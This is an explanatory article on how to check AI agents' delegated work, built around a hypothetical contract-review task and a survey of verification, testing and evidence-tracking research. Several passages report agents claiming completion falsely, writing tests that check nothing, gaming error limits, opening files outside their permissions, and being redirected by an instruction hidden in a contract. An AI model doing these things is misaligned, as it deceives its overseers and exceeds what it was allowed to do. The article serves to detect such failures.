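# Checking Delegated AI Work Against Its Specification

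## What it means to check delegated AI work

Delegated AI work is work that a person or organisation hands to an AI system, such as fixing a bug in a program or drafting a market analysis. The system is usually an agent, an AI model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and change records. When the agent returns its output, an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether to use it. Checking means gathering evidence for that decision. The evaluator judges the output against a specification, a statement of what the work must achieve and what constraints it must respect along the way.

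In a hypothetical case, a company has 4,000 supplier contracts. Some renew automatically, so the company owes fees for another term, often a year, unless it gives notice by a certain date. Nobody at the company knows which contracts renew this way. The head of purchasing asks an AI agent to read all 4,000 and list those that renew automatically, and the agent returns a list the same afternoon.

### One job from request to decision

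*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do digital work, breaks delegation into a request, the agent's actions and a check of the result against the request, followed by a decision.

In the contracts case, the request is one sentence long, and someone must add detail to make it a usable specification. They must decide which folder holds the current contracts, whether later amendments count, whether each entry must quote the clause it rests on, and whether the agent may write to suppliers to ask. Each decision can become an acceptance criterion, a condition settled before the work starts that the output must meet. The agent then reads the files and writes its list. The evaluator compares the list with some or all of the contracts and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for repair.

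The output does not have to be a document. If the head of purchasing had asked the agent to enter every renewal date in the company's contract database, the output would be a changed database. Someone might think the job was done at any of several points, which Xu and colleagues distinguish: the agent has issued a command, the database has acknowledged it, the field holds a date, and someone has confirmed that the date is correct. Reaching one of these points does not guarantee reaching the next.

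An agent's announcement that it has finished is weak evidence that the work meets its specification. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes agents that claim completion before the state required by the specification exists. It proposes that a separate program, rather than the agent, mark each requirement as met, and only when the required evidence is in. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make a similar point about a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another. A task's "completed" status under that protocol does not show that the requester has the result they wanted. In their account, showing this requires that the agent understood the request, the requester had the authority to make it, each action was permitted, the software behaved as the agent assumed, and someone observed the end state and any important side effects. An agent could produce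 an accurate list of contracts and still fail these conditions by opening personnel files it was not permitted to read.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats verification as the event that closes a job, making a provisional output final, releasing payment and fixing who is liable. Acceptance has much the same effect in a purchasing department, though the process is less formal. Once the head of purchasing accepts the list, nobody has a reason to reread the contracts that are missing from it. Tomašev and colleagues note that some errors surface only long after a job has closed, and they propose a period in which the requester can still dispute the result. A missing contract might go unnoticed until the supplier's invoice for another year arrives, which could easily be after any such period had ended.

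### Verification and validation

Checking involves two easily confused questions: whether the output meets the specification, and whether the specification captures what the requester wanted. Software engineers call the first verification and the second validation. Barry Boehm phrased them as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?", and his wording still appears in textbooks, including GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

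NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification and validation more exactly. Verification is proof that a product complies with each of its "shall" statements. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, and so meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. Tests, analyses, inspections and demonstrations can serve either purpose. The evaluator compares the product with the approved requirements during verification, and with an account of how people will actually use it during validation. NASA also advises validating early and often during design, while a change of direction is still affordable.

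Suppose the agent correctly lists every contract that has an automatic renewal clause, and no others. The head of purchasing wanted the list so the company could stop paying suppliers it no longer needs. But some contracts have no fixed term and run until somebody ends them. They never renew, so a correct list leaves them out, and the company goes on paying. Other contracts renew automatically, but their notice date passed last month, so listing them doesn't help this year. The list therefore passes verification even though it partly fails to serve its purpose. More careful verification would not reveal this, because the evaluator is comparing the list with the same sentence the agent worked from.

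Conversely, if an agent had added the open-ended contracts under a separate heading, it would have gone beyond its instructions, and an evaluator holding strictly to the specification might have rejected output that the head of purchasing would have preferred.

Xu and colleagues give an office example of the same gap, in which a report's numbers are all correct but the report fails to inform the decision it was meant to support. Zhu and Cai give the example of the request "Handle my travel", which leaves out the spending limit, which airports are acceptable, and whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The evaluator then has almost nothing to check the work against, and ends up writing the specification afterward from their own idea of a good trip.

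Writers on AI agents do not always use "verification" and "validation" as engineers do. Xu and colleagues count judgments about purpose and audience as verification, and Tomašev and colleagues define verifiability in terms of "validating" an outcome. The distinction matters more than the labels because a better test or a more attentive reviewer can fix poor verification, but a specification that doesn't describe what the requester needs has to go back to that person.

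### Two ways to decide wrongly

An evaluator who checks an output against a specification can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance means accepting an output that does not meet the specification, and a false rejection means rejecting one that does. These are separate from the agent's mistakes. If the agent leaves a renewing contract off the list, the output is defective, but a false acceptance occurs only if the evaluator then accepts the list. A check's detection rate is the share of defective outputs that it catches.

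Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective. Its check catches 70% of the defective ones and rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Rejected | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The organisation accepts 780 outputs, of which 60, or 7.7%, are defective. Without the check, 20% of accepted outputs would have been defective. But the organisation also discards or sends back 80 good outputs, more than a third of everything it rejects.

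The 7.7% is not a property of the check alone. If *d* is the share of outputs that are defective, *r* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false rejection among good outputs, then the defective share of what gets accepted is

*d*(1 − *r*) / [*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

The same check gives different results as the quality of the incoming work changes. If half of the 1,000 outputs are defective, the check accepts 600, of which 150 (25%) are defective. If only 50 are defective, it accepts 870, of which 15 (1.7%) are defective, but 95 of the 130 outputs it rejects are good. As agents improve, then, an unchanged check produces a higher proportion of false alarms among its rejections, and the people who handle them may well start to ignore the check.

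An organisation cannot get these figures from its accepted work alone, because a false acceptance looks like any other acceptance until something goes wrong. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, recommends that teams set aside time for validation and record error rates, review time and false acceptance rates. The false acceptance rate is the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to re-examine accepted work with a better check than the one it first passed.

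A sensible criterion also depends on what counts as one output. The contracts job can be treated as a single output (the list) or as 4,000 (a yes or no for each contract). Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent's errors are independent and it succeeds with probability *p* on one run, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. An agent that classifies each contract correctly 99.9% of the time can therefore expect to make about four mistakes in 4,000, and its chance of making none is under 2%. A criterion of "no mistakes" would reject nearly every list from this very good agent. A workable criterion would tolerate some errors, and would probably count a missed contract as worse than a wrongly listed one, since a wrongly listed contract takes somebody a few minutes to read and a missed one may cost a year's fees.

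### Why some work is easier to check

Tomašev and colleagues include verifiability among the properties a task has before anyone starts on it, alongside others such as complexity and duration. They use the term for how difficult and expensive it is to establish whether the outcome is right. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are highly verifiable, so the requester need not trust whoever did the work. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the requester needs either an agent they have good reason to trust or a lot of expensive oversight. They list subjectivity separately, as the extent to which success is a matter of preference, and give the example of a request for a compelling logo. Another property, reversibility, affects when the check has to happen. An evaluator can look over a drafted email at leisure, but must do so before it is sent because it can't be recalled afterward.

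Work is easiest to check when it ends in a structured final state that a program can inspect. Zhu and Cai give database fields, test results and transaction receipts as examples. This evidence does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Xu and colleagues describe several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring AI systems) built on this idea. One of them, WorkBench, gives an agent office tasks in a sandbox and then compares five databases with the correct result, regardless of how the agent did the tasks. The comparison has to cover more than the requested change, so WorkBench also counts side effects. An agent that books the right meeting but deletes another has not done the task correctly.

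No such comparison is available for "make this document accurate", another of Zhu and Cai's examples. They argue that an evaluator generally cannot reduce such a goal to one test and needs several layers of checking: automatic checks for whatever a program can verify, tests specific to the field, perhaps a second model, and a person responsible for any remaining ambiguity. Xu and colleagues report that expert judgment is still the reference for open-ended professional work. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects that clients had paid for, trained evaluators and subject experts decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the human's.

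Most paid work lies somewhere between these ends. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) breaks 894 occupations into 17,951 occupation-task pairs and uses an AI model to score them on eight dimensions. One dimension runs from deterministic verification, such as whether code compiles, to contested professional judgment, such as the outcome of psychotherapy. Another is whether the task leaves behind an object that someone can grade without having watched the work. A task can rate high on the second dimension and still be hard to verify, since people who read the same essay may disagree about it. The scores are based on a model's reading of short task descriptions, so they are better evidence that checkability has more than one dimension than of where any particular job falls.

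Whether work can be checked also depends on who is checking it and what resources they have. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a task as verifiable if a human expert can establish the truth about its outcome soon enough and for less than the requester is willing to pay. By that definition, the same task can be verifiable for a bank but not for a corner shop, because the bank may be willing to pay more to have it checked.

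Some parts of the contracts job are much easier to check than others. If each entry quotes its renewal clause, a reader can confirm a listed contract in under a minute, which is easier than finding the clause in the first place. To confirm that an unlisted contract has no renewal clause, somebody has to read all of it, including the amendments. The quick check therefore catches wrongly listed contracts but does little to catch missed ones, which are the expensive errors. A few clauses will also be so badly drafted that two lawyers would classify them differently.

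Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to design around such difficulties, which they call contract-first decomposition. A requester delegates a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex for that, the requester keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check. For example, "How exposed are we to unwanted renewals?" is hard to check directly, but it splits fairly well into questions about each contract: whether there is a renewal clause, how long the notice period is, and when it ends.

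This is good advice, but it seems optimistic to expect that everything will split this way. Verifying 4,000 entries does not verify the conclusion drawn from them, because someone still has to judge whether the exposure is worth worrying about. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can disagree on subjective tasks even when they grade with a precise rubric, a list of separately scored criteria.

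### Why the question has become pressing

When agents did jobs of a few minutes, a person could check the work by looking at the result, but the jobs have since become much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. By autumn, Xu and colleagues described coding agents that can, with a suitable setup, carry work across several days. Succeeding half the time on day-long tasks is remarkable, but the requester still receives failed work as often as sound work and has to find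 out which it is.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Progress is uneven probably partly because developers train models by rewarding success, which is far easier when a program can recognise it.

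People, meanwhile, read no faster than before. At ten minutes a contract, one person would need 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work, to reread what the agent read in an afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues describe human expertise as a potential bottleneck because people struggle to spot errors when they follow an agent's long chain of reasoning while switching between jobs.

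## Setting the criteria and the required evidence before work begins

A requester can avoid much of that reading by deciding, before the agent starts, what conditions the output must meet and what evidence the agent must hand over with it. If nobody told the agent to record where it found each renewal clause, someone will have to find the clauses again to check them.

### Criteria for the contracts job

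The head of purchasing asked for a list of the contracts that renew automatically. A version that an evaluator could apply might look like this:

1. Read every signed supplier contract in the current contracts folder as it stood on 1 December, along with its amendments. Return one row per contract, including contracts that do not renew.
2. Mark a contract "renews" if it has a fixed term and a further term follows unless the company gives notice. Include contracts that the supplier can extend without the company's agreement, but not those that continue only if the company asks. Mark contracts with no fixed term "open-ended" and the rest "ends".
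3. For each "renews" row, quote the renewal clause word for word, with its file and page, and give the last date for notice. For every other row, quote the clause that sets how long the contract runs.
4. Where two careful readers could disagree about a clause, mark the row "unclear", quote the clause and give both readings. A company lawyer will decide. At most 100 rows may carry this mark.
5. The "renews" rows may miss at most 1% of the contracts that renew, and at most 5% of those rows may be wrong. The 150 contracts worth over $100,000 a year must all be right.
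6. Write to one new spreadsheet. Do not open other folders, change existing files or databases, or contact anyone.

The definition is long because "renews automatically" has no single meaning. California's consumer law on subscriptions covers agreements that renew "at the end of a definite term for a subsequent term" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 17601*). It separately defines an agreement that runs until the customer cancels as a "continuous service" (FindLaw, *California Code, Business and Professions Code*). *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and lawyers, instead uses a "Renewal Term" label that includes extensions one party can impose by giving notice. Two agents following these two definitions would return different lists from the same folder without either making a mistake. The definition above is based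 on the purpose of the request, so it includes any fixed-term contract that will keep costing the company money if the company does nothing, and it also accounts for open-ended contracts.

Hendrycks and colleagues needed more than 100 pages of rules to define 41 kinds of contract clause, and each student trained for 70 to 100 hours before labelling anything. Few companies would do that for one job, but it gives some idea of how much a one-sentence request leaves the agent to decide.

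A program can check several of the criteria in seconds by counting the rows, searching each contract for the quoted words, and comparing the agent's activity log with the permitted folder. The error limits are harder to check because nobody knows in advance how many contracts renew. Someone has to reread a random sample to estimate the error rate, except for the 150 expensive contracts, which one person can read in full in about 25 hours. Without the cap on "unclear" rows, an agent could put every difficult clause in that category, meet the error limits easily, and leave the lawyer with most of the job.

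Requiring a quotation even when a contract does not renew is meant to catch renewing contracts that were wrongly marked as non-renewing. If a row includes the quotation "This agreement ends on 31 March 2027", a reader can check it against the contract. The quotation doesn't prove that the contract won't renew, since an amendment may have added a renewal clause, and such clauses are easy to overlook. In the *CUAD* contracts, the passages relevant to any one label made up about 0.25% of the text on average.

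A requester with time to settle only a few points should probably start with the limits on what the agent may do. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that when constraints were unclear, agents complied with them less well and seldom asked about them. It advises requesters to state which data the agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. They should also say whether they want the agent to diagnose a problem, propose a change or make the change. The study did not test this advice.

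Some evidence suggests that spelling out requirements helps. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a message with explicit requirements lowered the failure rate across eight models from 52% to 43%. A notice that described the reader but didn't include the requirements lowered it only to 50%. Writing requirements down is therefore worthwhile, but an evaluator should still expect many failures.

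### Where specifications fail

Requesters can write down only what occurs to them. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user who asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may well want an exception for emergency contacts. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistant agents, reports that agents often complete the explicit request but leave such requirements unmet until the user states them. Sometimes the missing detail changes the answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ticket prices varied by day and state residents paid less, but the question mentioned neither. Some answers were plainly wrong, such as those that used an estimated youth price because the agent could not find the real one.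 But an evaluator who has only the written question cannot tell which day's price to use or whether the family qualifies for the residents' rate. Requiring the agent to list every assumption that would change the result, preferably before it does the work, is a partial remedy.

Criteria also change once people see what they have asked for. Several participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues revised their goal after seeing partial or finished output, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. People may not be able to state their criteria much better in advance. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users who had asked an agent to improve their slides wanted to finish the editing themselves because they thought it would be too hard to explain what they wanted changed.

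The company could first run the agent on 50 of the contract files. The head of purchasing might see from the rows that she also needs the annual fee. She can then add that criterion and finalise the list before the agent reads the other 3,950. Any later change should be dated, so that the evaluator can tell a defect from a new requirement. Dating changes also makes it harder to quietly lower the standard to accept a decent-looking spreadsheet.

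A requester can also go wrong by replacing what they want with something easier to measure. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a post by an engineer who helps companies modernise old software, describes experts who received 2,500 words of AI-written documentation, scanned the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. Those lines were probably correct, but the parts that are easy to verify are usually also easy for a model to get right. The post recommends writing down what each check proves and what concrete result it will produce. For the contracts, the checks might be written as follows.

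| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet has one row for each of the 4,000 contracts | The agent left no contract out | Any of the entries |
| Each quotation appears in its file | The agent did not invent the clause | The clause may concern something else, or an amendment may have replaced it |
| A lawyer confirms or corrects each "renews" row | The listed contracts renew | Missed contracts |
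| Someone rereads a random sample of the other rows | Roughly how many contracts the agent missed | Missed contracts outside the sample |

The middle column is easy to overstate. Documentation can name a real component but describe its behaviour wrongly. Checking that everything named in the documentation exists in the code, and that the documentation covers all the code, therefore doesn't prove "no hallucinations", although Microsoft's own table lists it as proof.

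### Splitting the task until each part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, which splits a task until every part is verifiable, so that the parts have written criteria as well as the whole. The delegating agent may draw up several alternative splits and compare their expected cost, duration and chance of success, and it assigns some parts to people. Each part then gets its own specification, which pairs every performance requirement with the check that will determine whether it is met. The agent can skip this process for small, low-risk jobs, because the overhead would exceed their value.

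This framework is untested. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' identities, notes that Tomašev and colleagues released no protocol or implementation. The best evidence for splitting tasks comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Its system, MAKER, completed the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by giving each step to a separate model call and choosing each result by a vote among repeated attempts.

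Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five 99.1%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. MAKER's guarantee therefore assumes that each step succeeds more than half the time, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out. Under that assumption, the number of votes per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting does little when attempts share a mistake, and a badly drafted renewal clause could easily mislead all five attempts. MAKER discards outputs whose form suggests shared errors, but that might not help if the clause leads to a wrong answer that looks normal.

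The steps of that puzzle fit together by design, but in other work the whole can fail even when every part passes. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 maths problems that another model had split into intermediate steps. For 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every tested step separately but never solved the full problem, even when given an outline and the answers to the steps. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. On one problem, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed all eight attempts at the full problem, even when given both answers.

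Wang and colleagues chose problems on which a small model already showed this gap, so the percentages don't apply to maths in general. They also didn't separately test the final step, combining the intermediate results. Many of the attempts may have gone wrong there, and a team that splits up a job can also leave that step untested.

Formally verified code shows an even steeper drop. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which one function's specification has to guarantee what the next function relies on. Models had scored over 58% on earlier benchmarks of single functions, but the best model scored 2% on chains of functions, even with eight attempts. Even when a proof succeeds, the formal statement may not match the request. Sometimes the parts contradict each other. In the worst case that *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) reports,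 one model put the probability of an event at 0.84 and another put the probability of its not happening at 0.89. Each number is a valid probability, but the two should sum to 1 and instead sum to 1.73.

Something similar could happen with the contracts. Suppose a supplier has a framework agreement that renews every year, and 30 order forms that last as long as the framework does. An agent that reads each order form separately will find no renewal clause and mark it "ends". Each row passes its check, since the quotation is genuine and the order form has no renewal clause, but the company will owe another year's fees on all 30.

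The specification therefore needs criteria for how the parts connect. Here, the agent should read each order form with its framework agreement and list no contract twice, and someone should trace a few suppliers from first signature to latest invoice. Software teams similarly run integration tests as well as tests of each component.

Some tasks can't be split at all. An evaluator can use a rubric to score a letter asking a supplier for a lower price on accuracy, length and tone, but those scores don't show whether the letter is likely to work. For disputes over subjective work, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the worker put down a deposit. The requester could challenge the work by matching the deposit, and a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who gets the money. This would at least close the job, though people could still disagree about whether the letter was any good.

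### The evidence that should arrive with the output

For the contracts job, the evaluator needs the quoted clauses and their locations, a log of what the agent did, and a record of which version of each file it read. The log should come from the software that runs the agent, since the agent's own summary may be wrong. The version record can be a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. If the evaluator later can't find a quoted clause, they can use the hash to check whether the file has changed since the agent read it. If it hasn't, the agent got the quotation wrong.

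In May, Kadaboina (2026, *Pramāṇa*) proposed a standard format for such evidence, in which every important claim comes with a way to re-check it. The format distinguishes four types of claim, and the contracts job could produce all of them.

| Type | Example | How to re-check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The finance system gives the annual fee as $48,000 | Fetch the record and compare the figure |
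| Citation | Clause 14.2 provides for renewal | Fetch the file, compare its hash and look for the quoted words |
| Inference | Notice is due by 30 September, because the term ends on 31 December and the notice period is three months | Apply the stated rule to the stated premises again |
| Analogy | This clause closely resembles one that a lawyer has classed as renewing | Compute the similarity again and compare it with the recorded score |

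Each re-check has one of three results: verified, rejected or unverifiable. For measurements and citations, anyone who repeats the check on the same source gets the same result. For inferences and analogies, the result is repeatable only if the check follows a fixed procedure. If a language model does the check, a second run may give a different result, so the record shows only what the model received and how it answered.

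A valid record does not guarantee that the decision it documents was sound. Kadaboina gives the example of an insurance agent that offers an applicant a cheaper price tier. An examiner can confirm the applicant's credit score, find the quoted policy and reapply the pricing rule, and all three checks can pass even if the rule is unfair. The format also cannot stop someone from inventing a document and citing it accurately. An analogy with no recorded similarity score passes as long as the comparison ran, however poor the match. Kadaboina tested the insurance example with simulated data sources, so it shows how the format works but not how it would perform at a real insurer.

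In the contracts job, a citation could pass even though a later amendment had deleted the cited clause. If the agent never opened the amendment, it made no claim about the amendment for the evaluator to re-check. The evaluator would have to notice that the amendment was missing from the log.

### When one agent passes work to another

Pramāṇa leaves claims that combine several agents' work to a later version, but agents already pass work to one another. Suppose the company's agent, A, hands the contracts to B, a contract-reading service, which sends the 300 German ones to C, a translation agent run by another firm. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording the link between what a person authorised and what finally happens, points out that this link weakens each time work changes hands. The instruction that nobody is to contact the suppliers may never reach C. Tomašev and colleagues would have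 B pass on only the permissions C needs, which here means read access to 300 files.

Under the proposal, A first verifies B's own work, then uses signed attestations that B passes along to verify that B properly checked C's work. A has no agreement with C and may be unable to observe it, so A relies on B's ability to check translations, which a third party could certify.

A should therefore ask what B's check involved. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes labelling each result as unverified or as verified by the agent itself, another agent, a tool or a human. Such a label is more useful than a bare "done", although "human-verified" could describe either a lawyer's careful reading or a glance at the first page. A also still has the German originals, so it can have a few of them retranslated without relying on B.

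A digital signature shows who released a document and that nobody has altered it since. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software that hosts an agent signs each output, and the agent never holds the signing key. The evaluator can then establish which firm released exactly which text and whether each handover was authorised. The signature does not show whether the translation is right. If a malicious instruction hidden in a contract led C to change a notice period, C's host would still sign the resulting translation.

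Liu and Yu also require the host of the agent handing over work to sign the handover. Otherwise, someone who stole C's key could attach a new record to B's and make it look as though B had given them the work. Stealing both keys would defeat the scheme. The evidence added little time in a local test, where tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with it and 771 without it. Getting every participant to sign may be harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this requirement is not always enforceable when participants' systems differ.

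Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the agreements. If C mistranslates a notice period and the company misses a deadline, the company claims against B, which cannot excuse itself by blaming C, and B then claims against C. For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for renewed authority.

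Courts may assign responsibility differently. Kadaboina cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a vendor of AI hiring software as an "agent" of the employers who used it. The company still owes its supplier another year's fees, whatever it later recovers from B.

### Outputs designed to be checked

Even with good records, somebody has to read the output, and its design affects how long that takes. Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI products, argues in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* that if developers find their product's output hard to evaluate, its users probably do too, and that the developers should redesign the output before building elaborate evaluations. Husain gives the example of an agent that answers questions about business data. If it replies to a question about last quarter's net revenue with a single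 number, the user has to redo the work to check it. A better reply would give the definition of net revenue, the query, a breakdown by region or period, and a list of anything the agent could not verify.

Another tool wrote lesson plans for physical education teachers. Husain suggested that it start from a plan already in use at a school and mark its changes, so that a teacher had only a few edits to judge. A third tool turned patients' medical charts into expert reports that often ran to fifty pages or more, and a doctor could take as long to check one as to write it. Husain advised the founder to have the tool extract facts, link each to its page in the chart and point out contradictions. The doctor would settle the contradictions along the way, and the tool would assemble the report from facts the doctor had already checked.

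Husain suggests that designers ask what the user needs to check, what trusted thing the user can compare it with, what signals experts rely on, and what smaller units the user could accept or reject. This seems sensible, but the examples are sketches from consulting work, without measurements of whether users caught more errors. A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their own interface.

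For the contracts, the trusted reference is probably the company's own standard forms. Suppose 2,600 of the 4,000 contracts follow one of 12 forms and have no amendments. A lawyer can classify the 12 forms, and a program can confirm that the 2,600 match them apart from names, dates and prices. Even rereading all of the remaining 1,400 at ten minutes each would take 233 hours, compared with 667 for all 4,000.

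## Executable tests and what a pass shows

The contracts spreadsheet needs the last date for giving notice in every "renews" row. The agent could write a short program that takes a contract's end date and notice period and returns that date. The company can then test the program instead of working out every date by hand.

### How a test decides

An automated test runs a program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. If a term ends on 31 December 2027 and the notice period is three months, the expected result is 30 September 2027. The test passes if the program returns that date and fails if it returns anything else or crashes.

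A pass covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A program that always subtracted 92 days would pass this test, because 30 September is 92 days before 31 December. A term that ends on 30 April 2027 would expose the mistake, since the program would return 28 January. But whoever writes that test has to know the right date. Going back three months on the calendar gives 30 January, while leaving three full calendar months before the end of the term gives 31 January. The right date depends on the wording of the contract, so a programmer shouldn't guess.

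This is the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a source of the correct result for a given input, and somebody has to supply one before a test can be used to judge a program. Here the oracle would be a company lawyer, who could work out the dates for 20 contracts but not for thousands. For other programs, such as a simulation of next century's climate, nobody knows the correct results.

Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't solve this. An agent that takes three months to mean 92 days will probably make the same mistake in its expected results. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, a guide for software engineers, warns that agents make up test examples that succeed by the agents' own logic. Many agent-written tests also barely check the result. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak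 explicit checks or none. A test with no explicit check can catch a crash, but otherwise it passes whatever the program returns. Banik classified the tests by patterns in their code, so the figure doesn't show how many bugs they would miss.

### Testing without knowing the answer

Testers can check some of a program's behavior without an expected result for every input. A property-based test states a rule that all results must obey, and a tool then generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to find one that breaks it. For example, a notice date should never fall after the end of the term, and a longer notice period should never make the date later. Osmani lists rules that suit most software projects: decoding an encoded value returns the original, sorting a list doesn't change what is in it, and retrying an operation has the same effect as doing it once. When the tool finds a failure, it reduces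 the input to the smallest one that still fails, which makes the bug easier to find.

The program that always subtracts 92 days obeys both rules about notice dates, so it would pass these tests. Better rules would help, but even thousands of test inputs are only a sample, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. Moving the end of a term from 30 April 2027 to 30 April 2028 should move the notice date by exactly one year. Because 2028 is a leap year, the 92-day program returns 28 January 2027 and 29 January 2028, so it fails. The test catches the mistake even though nobody has settled whether the right day is the 30th or the 31st.

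The company can test the agent's reading of the contracts in the same way. Replacing the supplier's name throughout a contract shouldn't change how the agent classifies it, but deleting the only renewal clause from a contract that renews should change the classification. Metamorphic tests reveal inconsistency, but they can't show that a consistent answer is right. For example, an agent that marked every contract "ends" would pass the name-change test.

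A differential test runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their results. If the finance department has an old spreadsheet that calculates notice dates, the company can run both programs on 10,000 random terms and ask the lawyer only about the disagreements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a larger example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests compare the replacement's results with those of NetworkX, including on awkward inputs such as empty networks, and a separate test requires the replacement to be at least 5,000 times as fast on average.

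ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May, applies the idea to entire programs. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent receives documentation and a program that it can run but not read, and has to rebuild the program. The original program serves as the oracle, so no one has to work out the correct results separately, but the original's mistakes also count as correct. If the finance department's spreadsheet also subtracts 92 days, the two programs will agree on every date and the test will pass.

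### Testing the tests with broken programs

A company that has a set of tests still doesn't know how many mistakes they would catch. Mutation testing estimates this by making small deliberate errors in a working program and running the tests on each broken copy, or mutant. One mutant of the notice-date program might add the notice period instead of subtracting it, and another might treat months as weeks. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail the tests.

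Suppose a tool makes 40 mutants of the program and the tests reject 31, a score of 77.5%. Of the nine survivors, three return the same date as the original for every possible input, so no test could reject them. Leaving them out raises the score to 31 out of 37, or 84%. The other six are more useful than the score, because each shows a mistake that the tests would miss and suggests a test to add.

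Mutation testing tools can only alter code that exists, so they can miss requirements the program doesn't implement. If nobody thought about contracts that count notice in working days, neither the program nor its mutants will contain code for them, and the tests could score 100% without covering them.

When an agent fixes a bug, the original code can serve as a mutant for checking the agent's tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. The benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the code from before the fix and requires them to fail. A test that passes on both versions gives no evidence that the fix works. The check is easy to run, but many real tests would not pass it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for slow software, found that in 17 of 28 cases the tests that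 came with accepted fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Slow code usually returns the right answer, so a test has to measure speed to detect the difference.

Real mistakes can be subtler than the ones a tool inserts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) started from 484 wrong solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. The researchers added 493 tests, which rejected 264 of the wrong solutions, or 55%. They could not improve the tests for another 81 tasks. In most of these, the reference solution was the only passing solution that was correct, so the researchers had no other correct solution to check whether a new test was too strict.

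### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Tests may catch most functional errors and still pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR measured how often this happens in a study published in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The agent receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on the old code and should continue to pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.

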